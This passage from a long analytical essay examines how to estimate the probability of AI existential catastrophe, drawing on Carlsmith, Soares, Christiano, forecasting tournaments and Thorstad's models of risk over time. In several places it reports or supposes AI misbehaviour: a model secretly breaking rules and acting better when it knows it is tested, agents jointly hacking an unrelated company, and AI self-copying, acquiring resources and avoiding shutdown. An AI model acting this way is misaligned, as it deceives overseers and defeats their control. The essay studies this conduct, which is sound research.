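| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 100% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause very great damage | 65% | 95% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% |
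| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to about 10%. The totals are lower because of the 2070 deadline. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces that deadline with the "not-too-distant future". Removing the deadline might raise the totals less than it seems, since Soares thought humanity would have much better odds if such systems arrived later.

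Soares objected that a long chain of steps tends to produce a low answer whatever its subject, a mistake he calls the multi-stage fallacy. A cautious person who gives each step a 50% chance gets 12.5% with three steps and about 1.6% with six. The number of steps shouldn't affect the answer, because each step that comes true suggests that the theory behind the predictions is a good one, which ought to make the remaining steps more likely. Soares himself got 77% when he divided the argument into three steps and 69% when he used six, and he took the difference as a sign that he too had failed to correct fully for the fallacy.

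Survival can also seem to depend on a long series of conditions. Soares gave the example of someone who thinks humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of all three is only 22.5%. He has since argued that a great many things must go right for humanity to survive, though he accepts that they are correlated. Listing more of them can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

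Carlsmith replied that some claims do depend on several things happening together, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards get struck by lightning during a shark attack. He thought a good breakdown should show how much an argument depends on such coincidences and should list any shared cause as a separate premise. He also doubted that survival strictly requires all three of Soares's conditions. If humanity has a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, the total chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 46%.

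A person can check her numbers by estimating the probabilities of catastrophe and survival separately. If she gets 5% and 22.5%, they add up to only 27.5% instead of 100%, so some of her estimates must be too low. The check can't show which ones, but it prevents her from getting a low risk simply by dividing catastrophe rather than survival into steps.

### Uncertainty about each step

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* examines how disagreement about the steps affects the estimated risk. Bates asked 42 people with an interest in AI risk to estimate the probability of six steps similar to Carlsmith's, assuming people invent AGI. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. The geometric mean of the results was only 1.6%, and about half were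 below 3%.

For example, suppose there are two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is 25%, the same as multiplying the average probabilities (50% × 50%), but three of the four are below 10% because one low probability is enough to make the product low.

Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, which is compatible with a large expected loss. If the simulated results average about 15%, as Bates suggests, and half of them are below 3%, then the other half must average at least 27%. The expected value of the future depends on the average, as it did with Freitas-Groff's reference classes, so the 1.6% figure doesn't show that *f* is small. Someone could expect to lose more than a tenth of the future's value to AI and still think it more likely than not that the true risk is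 under 3%.

The result also depends on drawing each step's answer independently, and Bates accepts that the method fails if the steps are correlated. Someone who expects alignment to be hard may also expect humans to lose control, but the simulation can combine her answer to one question with an optimist's answer to the other. If the two steps in the example always share the same probability, the product is either 1% or 81%, and the average rises from 25% to 41%. When Bates asked the same people directly for the overall risk, their average answer was 23.2%, higher than the 18.7% from multiplying the steps. A modest correlation could explain the gap, but so could ambiguous survey questions.

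### Christiano's later estimates

After 2019, Christiano continued to use his argument about the limited number of large problems. In December 2021, he told Filan that humanity couldn't take many losses of 20% before it had no potential left, and that failing to align AI accounted for only a minority of humanity's expected shortfall. In 2023, he published a longer list of estimates, most of them for other quantities.

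| Year | What Christiano estimated | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Expected loss of the future's value from failing to align AI | 10% |
| 2021 | Expected loss of the future's value from failing to align AI | 10% to 20% |
| 2023 | Chance that AI systems built by humans take over | 15% |
| 2023 | Chance of any AI takeover, including by systems that AI builds | 22% |
| 2023 | Chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, from any cause | 20% |
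| 2023 | Chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI, from any cause | 46% |

Christiano's 10% from 2019 and his later 46% measure different things, so they don't show that his estimate rose. The 10% is an expected loss from one kind of failure, whereas the 46% is a probability that also covers wars and other disasters that don't involve a takeover. The closest match to the 10% is his 15%, because in both cases he left out AI systems that other AI systems build. If a takeover of this kind reduces the future's value by two thirds on average, a 15% chance of one gives an *f* of 10%, the same as in 2019, so his view may not have changed. He warned that his numbers were good to only about half a significant figure.

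Even the 46% is compatible with his original argument. If all those outcomes destroyed all value and nothing else reduced it, *R* would be 54%, which allows at most five independent problems that each reduce value by a tenth.

### What would change Christiano's mind

In 2019, Christiano told AI Impacts that he expected to learn a good deal from more powerful AI systems. He wanted to see whether an AI ever behaved well only to win people's trust and betray them later, "despite modest effort to prevent it". He also wanted to see how AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations, and whether they exploit knowledge that their human overseers lack. He thought he could also learn from how well institutions solve problems analogous to AI safety.

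In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model tasks in which it could secretly break rules or withhold information. It did so in about 13% of cases, but the rate fell to 0.4% after the researchers trained it not to. The initial rate supports the pessimists, since it shows that deception can appear without anyone intending it, while the fall supports Christiano's hope that people can cope with problems as they arise. However, the model behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested, so the training may have worked less well than it appeared to. Carlsmith had warned of a similar problem, that penalising an AI for lying might teach it only to avoid lies that people would detect.

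Harm outside a laboratory would be stronger evidence for pessimism. Suppose a developer tests AI agents for hacking skills, and many of them cooperate to break into an unrelated company's systems. The agents would have ignored the limits of their task, and Steinhardt lists coordination in large groups among the features that could make AI dangerous. But if the agents were only trying to score well, this would still fall far short of the betrayal Christiano described. Because the developer asked them to hack, it would also be better evidence about agents that overstep a dangerous task than about agents that turn on people during ordinary work.

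Developers' reactions to such an incident would be evidence about institutions. A company that gave up releasing a new flagship model would presumably make a real sacrifice, so its decision would somewhat support the saving throw in which people decline to build or release dangerous AI. A short, voluntary pause in training would be weaker evidence, because it wouldn't show what the company would do if a rival kept going. Carlsmith worries about that situation because incautious developers put pressure on cautious ones.

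### How far incidents should move an estimate

Carlsmith calls early, correctable failures of this kind "warning shots". They are evidence that current alignment methods don't work well, but they also give people time and a reason to respond. Christiano said in 2019 that he would worry less about alignment turning out to be very hard if the evidence for this were clear enough to convince a broad group of people, since most of them don't want to build an AI that destroys everything. A warning shot can therefore raise the probability that alignment is hard while lowering the probability of catastrophe if it is.

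Soares pointed out that the coronavirus pandemic cost about $10 trillion and still hadn't led governments to ban risky research on viruses, so he predicted that people would also fail to act on any warning of danger from AI. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but noted that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as those at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, had provoked strong reactions. He expected that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, research bans and intense international coordination would follow. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change people's minds, but he thought that few AI systems would be able to do that much damage and yet be unable to kill everyone.

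More capable systems should be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will detect, so Carlsmith expects warning shots to become rarer at some point whether or not alignment has improved. A fall in incidents is therefore good evidence of progress only if researchers have some other way to check what the systems are trying to do.

Nobody can calculate the Bayes factors for such events, but rough guesses show how much the events could matter. Most people on both sides expected AI systems to misbehave at some stage, so no single incident should have a very large factor. Suppose deception in tests is 1.5 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, a hacking attack by AI agents is twice as likely, and a pause by developers afterwards is only 0.7 times as likely. If each factor allows for the other events, the combined factor is 1.5 × 2 × 0.7 = 2.1. Seeing all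 three events would then raise a 10% probability of catastrophe to about 19%, and a 0.6% probability to about 1.3%.

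## Whether different priors explain forecasters' disagreement

If two people start from different priors but agree on every Bayes factor, the ratio between their odds stays the same. Different priors may be one reason why forecasters who have debated AI risk for months still disagree widely.

The mathematician Robert Aumann showed that rational people with the same priors must reach the same probability once each person's probability is common knowledge. If people still disagree after exchanging estimates, their priors differ, their actual estimates aren't common knowledge, or at least one of them isn't reasoning as the theorem requires. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors particularly problematic.

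### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including AI researchers, biologists and people who study existential risk in general. Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts and written explanations in teams. The institute hoped that the subject experts and skilled forecasters would learn from each other.

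The institute offered prizes for good explanations as well as accurate forecasts. Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to questions about extinction because nobody can wait until 2100 to pay a forecaster. For questions beyond 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast.

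The table gives the superforecasters' median estimates, as reported by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. An event counts as a catastrophe if it kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
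| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% |

(The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey, because the tournament's funders worried about spreading dangerous information.)

AI experts gave much higher figures for AI, 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, for all causes together, the median expert gave 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. Despite this gap in their estimates, both groups put AI first when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks.

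The superforecasters gave no single threat close to a 10% chance of causing extinction, which fits Christiano's low prior. But the questions covered only the period up to 2100 and left out permanent dictatorships, moral errors and other ways of losing value without mass death.

### A gap that was not only about AI

In percentage points, the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, but the relative differences for these two risks were similar. The AI experts' estimate of extinction from AI was about 8 times the superforecasters'. A reader of the announcement noted that the nuclear experts' estimate of extinction from nuclear war, 0.55%, was 7.4 times the superforecasters'. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks.

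Expertise in AI can't easily explain this pattern, since it gives nobody a reason to worry more about nuclear war. The pattern would make sense if some people simply think disasters of all kinds are more likely than others do. Selection would also explain it, since people often choose to study a threat because it concerns them. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those experts who stayed may have been unusually open to the idea that the world could end.

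The format in which people give their estimates may matter too. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute staff member expected a much smaller effect among the participants, because most experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but even a tenfold effect would exceed the gap between the two groups.

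### Why so few people changed their minds

Neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were updating methodically on evidence, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and ran little risk of being embarrassed by events in their lifetimes.

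The lack of movement doesn't establish this by itself, since careful reasoners with different priors also keep disagreeing when they learn little new. Karger and colleagues have better evidence from the participants most worried about AI, who made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and who overestimated how worried other participants were. A high prior for AI risk could explain the extreme forecasts, but it less easily explains the mistake about other participants' opinions.

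The format may have made persuasion harder. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the question. Another doubted that people could discuss such complex topics well in comment threads. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was not enough time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions.

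### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The institute tested these explanations in April and May 2023, in a project described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended or approved the concerned participants, who included AI safety researchers.

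The sceptics read material on AI risk and could question specialists. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the ones Ord and Christiano use, because it excludes AI taking control of a populous and productive world.

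| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The odds implied by the two medians differed by a factor of about 330 at the start and 210 at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited news from outside the debate, namely how politicians and the public reacted to AI that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only one mentioned a base rate, having learned more about how many species died out after humans appeared.

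Misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, since in a final survey each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group did. The small movement is also not unusual for projects in which opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

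### Base rates and the burden of proof

The two groups started from different reference classes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species. These reference classes are close to the ones behind Freitas-Groff's lowest and highest estimates, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. That range covers nearly all of the gap between the groups' medians. Different reference classes could therefore explain almost the whole gap, even if both groups gave the same weight to every argument.

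Some concerned participants doubted that base rates were much use. One said they would not help if AI made the economy grow by 15% a year. Another thought that different reference classes implied different priors, which "should at least cast doubt on extremely confident starting points". This is a fair objection to the lowest estimates. Someone who gives a 5% chance that the species comparison is the right one, and thinks it implies a 20% risk, has a prior of at least 1%, more than eight times the sceptics' median.

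People on each side also thought the other had more to prove. One sceptic saw no argument strong enough to justify high certainty that a superintelligent AI would decide to eliminate or subjugate nearly everyone. Another sceptic's list of the best arguments for concern included the complaint that sceptics had given no convincing reason to dismiss the danger of AI systems seeking resources and their own survival. A concerned participant summed up the sceptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and her own side's as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". The two sides disagreed about which outcome needs more things to happen together, as did Soares and Carlsmith.

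An estimate of 20% doesn't require high certainty, but reaching it from a prior of 0.12% takes a combined Bayes factor of about 210, compared with 4.75 from a prior of 5%. Appeals to the burden of proof can't settle which prior is right.

### Differences about speed and survival

Part of the disagreement was about whether an AI that killed most people would kill everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The medians were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group. Dividing each group's median for existential catastrophe by its median for this question suggests, roughly, that the sceptics expected about one in eight such disasters to become an existential catastrophe, and the concerned group five in eight. This difference accounts for a factor of about 5 in the roughly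 170-fold gap between their forecasts of existential catastrophe.

Differences over timing explain more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

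The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, to at least one of three outcomes: human extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population caused by misaligned AI, or a fall in average human wellbeing to below 4 out of 10 because of AI misalignment, accidents or misuse. Their odds differed by a factor of only about 1.6. Some of these outcomes might be temporary, so the 30% is not an *f*, but if they cost a third of the future's value on average, *f* would be 10%. A sceptic about catastrophe by 2100 could therefore agree with Christiano's estimate, which has no such deadline.

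A survey that some tournament participants answered afterwards showed a similar pattern. One question asked them to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and give the probability of human extinction by 2100 or 2200.

| Estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
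| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The comparison isn't exact, because the last two rows don't specify a cause. Still, the relative gap shrinks when both groups assume that AGI comes fairly soon, and it shrinks further when the forecasts cover another century.

### How much the near-term questions explained

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might narrow the gap. Participants gave quick forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated how likely it was to resolve positively and what they would think about AI risk if it did.

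One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if such a group found this, and the concerned group would be reassured if it didn't. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the expected difference between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Questions about AI's near-term effect on the economy would reduce it less.

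Everything learned by 2030 could together close more than 5% of the gap, since nobody forecast how they would react to several surprises at once. Probability theory also limits how far anyone can expect to move. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% can see at most a 0.6% chance of ever raising it to 20%, since a larger chance would already put her estimate above 0.12%. The institute points out that if a single question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

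The concerned participants' most informative questions were mostly about progress in aligning AI, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. For both groups, another very informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change among trusted people would signal surprising new information, though it could also reflect social pressure.

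### What track records show

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The full study, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, describes this as "overall performance parity".

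Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

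Each result was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the four were independent, their combined Bayes factor for the experts' view of AI progress would be about 65. But they all reflect the same rapid improvement in AI, so the true factor may be closer to 3 or 4. The superforecasters were more accurate on clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

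The AI results count against low estimates of extinction risk that depend on AI advancing slowly. But when the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their estimate rose only to 1%, half of what the experts in that survey gave without the assumption. Most of the sceptics in the later project already expected very capable AI by 2100. Faster progress therefore removes one reason for their low estimates, but others remain, such as how hard it would be to kill everyone.

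Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no catastrophe is right until one happens, even if the risk was large, so the rules' success doesn't necessarily support the sceptics' belief that the world changes slowly.

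The same problem affects any attempt to test extinction estimates directly. The superforecasters gave a 0.0001% chance of extinction from AI by 2030, and the experts gave 0.02%. If humanity survives until then, the Bayes factor in favour of the superforecasters will be 1.0002. Suppose instead that humanity faced a series of independent threats, and that for each one superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction and experts gave 3%. Humanity would have to survive 113 of them before its survival was 20 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts'.

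If the most accurate short-term forecasters agreed about long-term risks, their agreement might still be indirect evidence about those risks. In the tournament, however, accuracy had almost no correlation with risk estimates. Research on superforecasters mostly covers questions that resolve within two years, although Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which experts beat simple base rates over 25 years on some types of question.

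People who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth on this measure, called reciprocal scoring, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because the experts' figure comes from only five people. Superforecasters also scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, which may just mean that they knew one another well.

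### Priors, evidence or the weight of arguments

A difference in evidence fits the results least well. The two groups in the later project had read and discussed much of the same material but still disagreed widely. Some experts may have knowledge that is hard to put into words, but to explain the disagreement, it would have to be very persuasive to them and almost impossible to pass on in eight weeks.

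Priors are harder to separate from the weight people give to arguments, because different combinations of the two can produce the same final estimates. Suppose both groups start at 0.12%. If the sceptics think the arguments have a Bayes factor of 1 and the concerned group thinks it is about 210, they end at 0.12% and 20%. They would reach the same estimates if both groups used a factor of 5 but the sceptics started at 0.024% and the concerned group at 4.8%.

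The participants' explanations suggest that they disagreed partly because they started with different assumptions about how fast the world changes, and partly because the sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The similar gap on nuclear war suggests that some of the difference in priors has nothing to do with AI. But the sceptics mainly had a low prior for disaster this century, and their thousand-year estimates show much less confidence that AI will turn out well.

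Researchers could learn more by asking people to estimate the probability of an unfamiliar risk before they hear any arguments about it, and again after each argument. If different priors cause the disagreement, estimates should differ from the start, and each argument should multiply everyone's odds by about the same amount. If people disagree because they weigh the arguments differently, their estimates should start close together and move apart. The institute also wants to know whether sceptics distrust multi-step arguments in other debates, and whether that distrust is correlated with accuracy. Questions that can be resolved within a few years would be best for testing this.

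A clear finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would provide another test. If the groups differ only in their priors, and agree beforehand on how likely the finding would be with and without a coming catastrophe, it should multiply both groups' odds of catastrophe by the same factor. If the sceptics have been discounting theory, it should shift their odds much more than the other group's. Both groups would also have to agree in advance on what counts as such a finding. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that someone who expects AI to be dangerous may read "an AI resisted being shut down" as defiance of a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless case that only technically meets the definition.

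## How much decisions depend on the prior

After eight weeks of debate about AI, the median forecasts of the sceptics and the concerned participants still differed about 170-fold. Whether a gap of that size should change what people do depends on the decision they face. Christiano gave AI Impacts a rough calculation that can be repeated with other numbers. He guessed that if people understood AI alignment really well, they could cut the expected loss from 10% of the future's value to 5%. Few people work on the problem, so he thought one more person could easily contribute a thousandth of that improvement:

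5% × 1/1,000 = 1 in 20,000

Christiano called this a good deal. He had in mind about a thousand people working full time for 20 years, so each year of one person's work would gain about 1/400,000 of the future's value.

The next table shows the same calculation for smaller losses, assuming the same effort always halves the loss. The last two columns give one person's contribution in lives, first counting only the 8 billion people alive today and then counting the 10 quadrillion good lives in the earlier illustration of the future.

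| *f* without the work | One person's contribution | Lives, counting only people alive today | Lives, counting 10 quadrillion future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 | 400,000 | 500 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 200,000 | 40,000 | 50 billion |
| 0.01% | 1 in 20 million | 400 | 500 million |

### When large stakes hide the difference

Suppose a woman could instead earn money and give $200,000 a year for 20 years to a charity that saves a life for every $4,000, which would save 1,000 lives. If she counts only people alive today, work on AI does better when *f* is 10% or 1% and worse when it is 0.01%. The two options are equally good when *f* is 0.025%. The sceptics' median of 0.12% is higher than that, so even they might prefer work on AI if Christiano is right about how much one person can do.

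If she counts 10 quadrillion future people, work on AI does better than the charity in every row. The break-even *f* falls to 1 in 5 billion, which is 5,000 times lower than the estimate of the project's most sceptical participant. With stakes this large, her prior hardly affects the choice.

The prior matters much more when both options affect the long-run future. Suppose engineered pandemics have an *f* of 2%, and a thousand people could halve that loss too. Each person working on pandemics would then save 1/100,000 of the future's value. A person working on AI would save five times as much if AI's *f* is 10%, but only half as much if it is 1%. A larger future population would raise the value of both options in the same proportion, so it wouldn't change how they compare.

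Some philosophers also distrust arguments in which a vast payoff makes up for a tiny probability. Someone who accepted every such argument would give their savings to any stranger who promised a large enough reward, however unlikely the stranger was to deliver it. This worry may not apply to a chance of 1 in 20,000, since people wear seat belts because of yearly risks of roughly that size. A chance of 1 in 20 million is more like the chance of winning a lottery, but the thousand people together have a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing the loss in the bottom row.

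### Constant risk in every century

Christiano's calculation gives a share of the future's value, so a decision also depends on how much the future is worth. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high should expect a less valuable future. He adapts a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, whom he credits in an earlier working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022).

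In the model, each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving the first *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ. Adding up the expected value of every century gives

total value = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

The whole future is worth 5*v* if *r* is one in six, as Ord estimates for this century, and 999*v* if *r* is 0.1%.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *k* and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *kr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which comes to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

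*kr* × *v*/*r* = *kv*

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given percentage doesn't depend on the size of the risk, *r*, because a higher risk leaves more to prevent but also shortens the future that people are protecting. A 10% cut gains 0.1*v* whether *r* is one in six or one in a thousand, and eliminating this century's risk gains only *v*.

A project that cuts risk by a fixed number of percentage points does less good when risk is high. Lowering *r* this century from 20% to 19% gains 0.05*v*, while lowering it from 2% to 1% gains 0.5*v*. The effect is stronger with growth. If each century is worth more than the last by a constant amount, cutting this century's risk by 10% gains 0.5*v* when *r* is 20% and 50*v* when *r* is 0.2%. Without growth, even cutting the risk by 10% in every future century gains only about 0.56*v* when *r* is 20%.

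An *f* of 10% can therefore be a large share of a small total. In this model, this century's risk reduces the future's expected value by a fraction *r*. A risk of one in six easily exceeds Christiano's threshold, but removing it adds only the value of one more century.

Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but he accepts that it may still be quite valuable. The model supports this. In Christiano's calculation, one person removes 1/2,000 of the risk. If a century contains 10 billion good lives, that gains the equivalent of 5 million lives, whatever *r* is. This is tiny compared with 10 quadrillion, but 5,000 times what the donor in the example could save.

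### If the risk later falls

The result changes if this century is unusually dangerous. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the time of perils, when a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If the risk is *r* this century and falls to *s* in every later century, surviving this century is worth *v*/*s*, and the gain from the same cut is

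*krv* ÷ *s*

| Risk this century | Gain from a 10% cut if the risk stays constant | Gain if the risk falls to 0.01% after this century |
|---|---|---|
| One in six | 0.1*v* | 167*v* |
| 1% | 0.1*v* | 10*v* |
| 0.1% | 0.1*v* | 1*v* |

A high estimate of risk makes mitigation more valuable only in the last column. So a person who argues for mitigation because the risk is high also needs to believe that the risk will fall.

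The dangerous period also has to be short for the gain to be large. If the risk is 20% a century during that period and 0.01% a century afterwards, Thorstad finds that cutting this century's risk by 10% gains 160*v* if the period lasts two centuries, 27*v* if it lasts ten and 0.1*v* if it lasts fifty. He compares this to facing a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving the first day if the danger will last for a weekend, but if it will last for a year, you will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time you have.

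Cutting the risk can have a high expected value even if the risk is unlikely to fall later. If a person gives a 10% probability to the sharp fall in the table and otherwise expects a constant risk of one in six, a 10% cut gains about 17*v* in expectation. As with fragile and robust worlds, nearly all the expected value can come from an unlikely possibility.

Christiano's premise that the future keeps much of its value implies a similar belief. Suppose a future without risk would last a billion years, with every century worth the same. A constant risk would have to be about 1 in 6 million per century for half of that value to remain. Anyone who thinks both that *R* is large and that risk this century is several per cent must expect the risk to fall very steeply.

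### Arguments about whether risk will fall

People who think risk is high usually attribute it to new technology. Thorstad points out that later technology will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its technology. Ord expects a maturing civilisation to become more prudent, patient and united, but Thorstad finds too little detail about how this would happen or how much it would lower the risk.

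Thorstad tests the idea by looking at what would happen if the world united. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people whose safety their governments consider by no more than 20. But a fall in risk from one in six to 0.01% is a factor of about 1,700. The comparison is loose because uniting the world's governments would also remove many reasons for war and arms races, which could lower the risk by much more than a factor of 20. Unity could also make a permanent dictatorship more likely.

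In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, consumption creates risk and work on safety reduces it. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they have reason to move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

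Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that consumption is the main cause of risks such as engineered pandemics and hostile AI. Safety research can also be dangerous. A technology for deflecting asteroids away from the earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord himself thinks developing one would be a bad idea. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety. In practice, each country would prefer others to pay, and politicians think about the next election. An EA Forum commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggested that the result depends mainly on assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast. If so, the model shows what would follow if safety research were very effective, but gives little reason to expect that it will be.

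Settling other planets could protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 this century. Thorstad doubts that colonists on Mars would be safe from an AI able to take over the earth, or from people who had released a deadly pathogen here and might send it there too. Settlements in distant star systems would have years of warning, but they probably won't exist for many millennia. Rendall (2024) criticizes Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils* but shares the worry that humanity won't last without some "real game-changer".

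AI might be such a change. Thorstad mentions the argument that advanced AI could put civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage every other risk, but he leaves it aside because it raises too many further questions. This is a large omission for anyone deciding whether to work on AI. Also, if people succeed in aligning the first very powerful AI systems, they might not face that risk again, whereas the risk from asteroids recurs every century. But powerful AI could also make new weapons easier to build, so solving alignment would not by itself make the future safe.

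### A prior against the most influential century

A time of perils would make the present exceptional, and the philosopher William MacAskill has argued that we should be slow to believe that it is. He measures a time's influence by how much good an altruist who cares about the long-run future could do then with a given amount of resources. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), he suggested a 0.01% chance that civilisation lasts a trillion years, which gives an expected lifespan of a million centuries. Only one century can be the most influential, so his prior for this one was 1 in a million, or 1 in 100,000 if he counted only the first tenth of history.

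MacAskill later corrected this reasoning. He had meant that if civilisation lasts *n* centuries, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1/*n*. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) counts people instead of centuries. If there will be 100 trillion people, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If there will be a trillion trillion, it is 1 in a million trillion.

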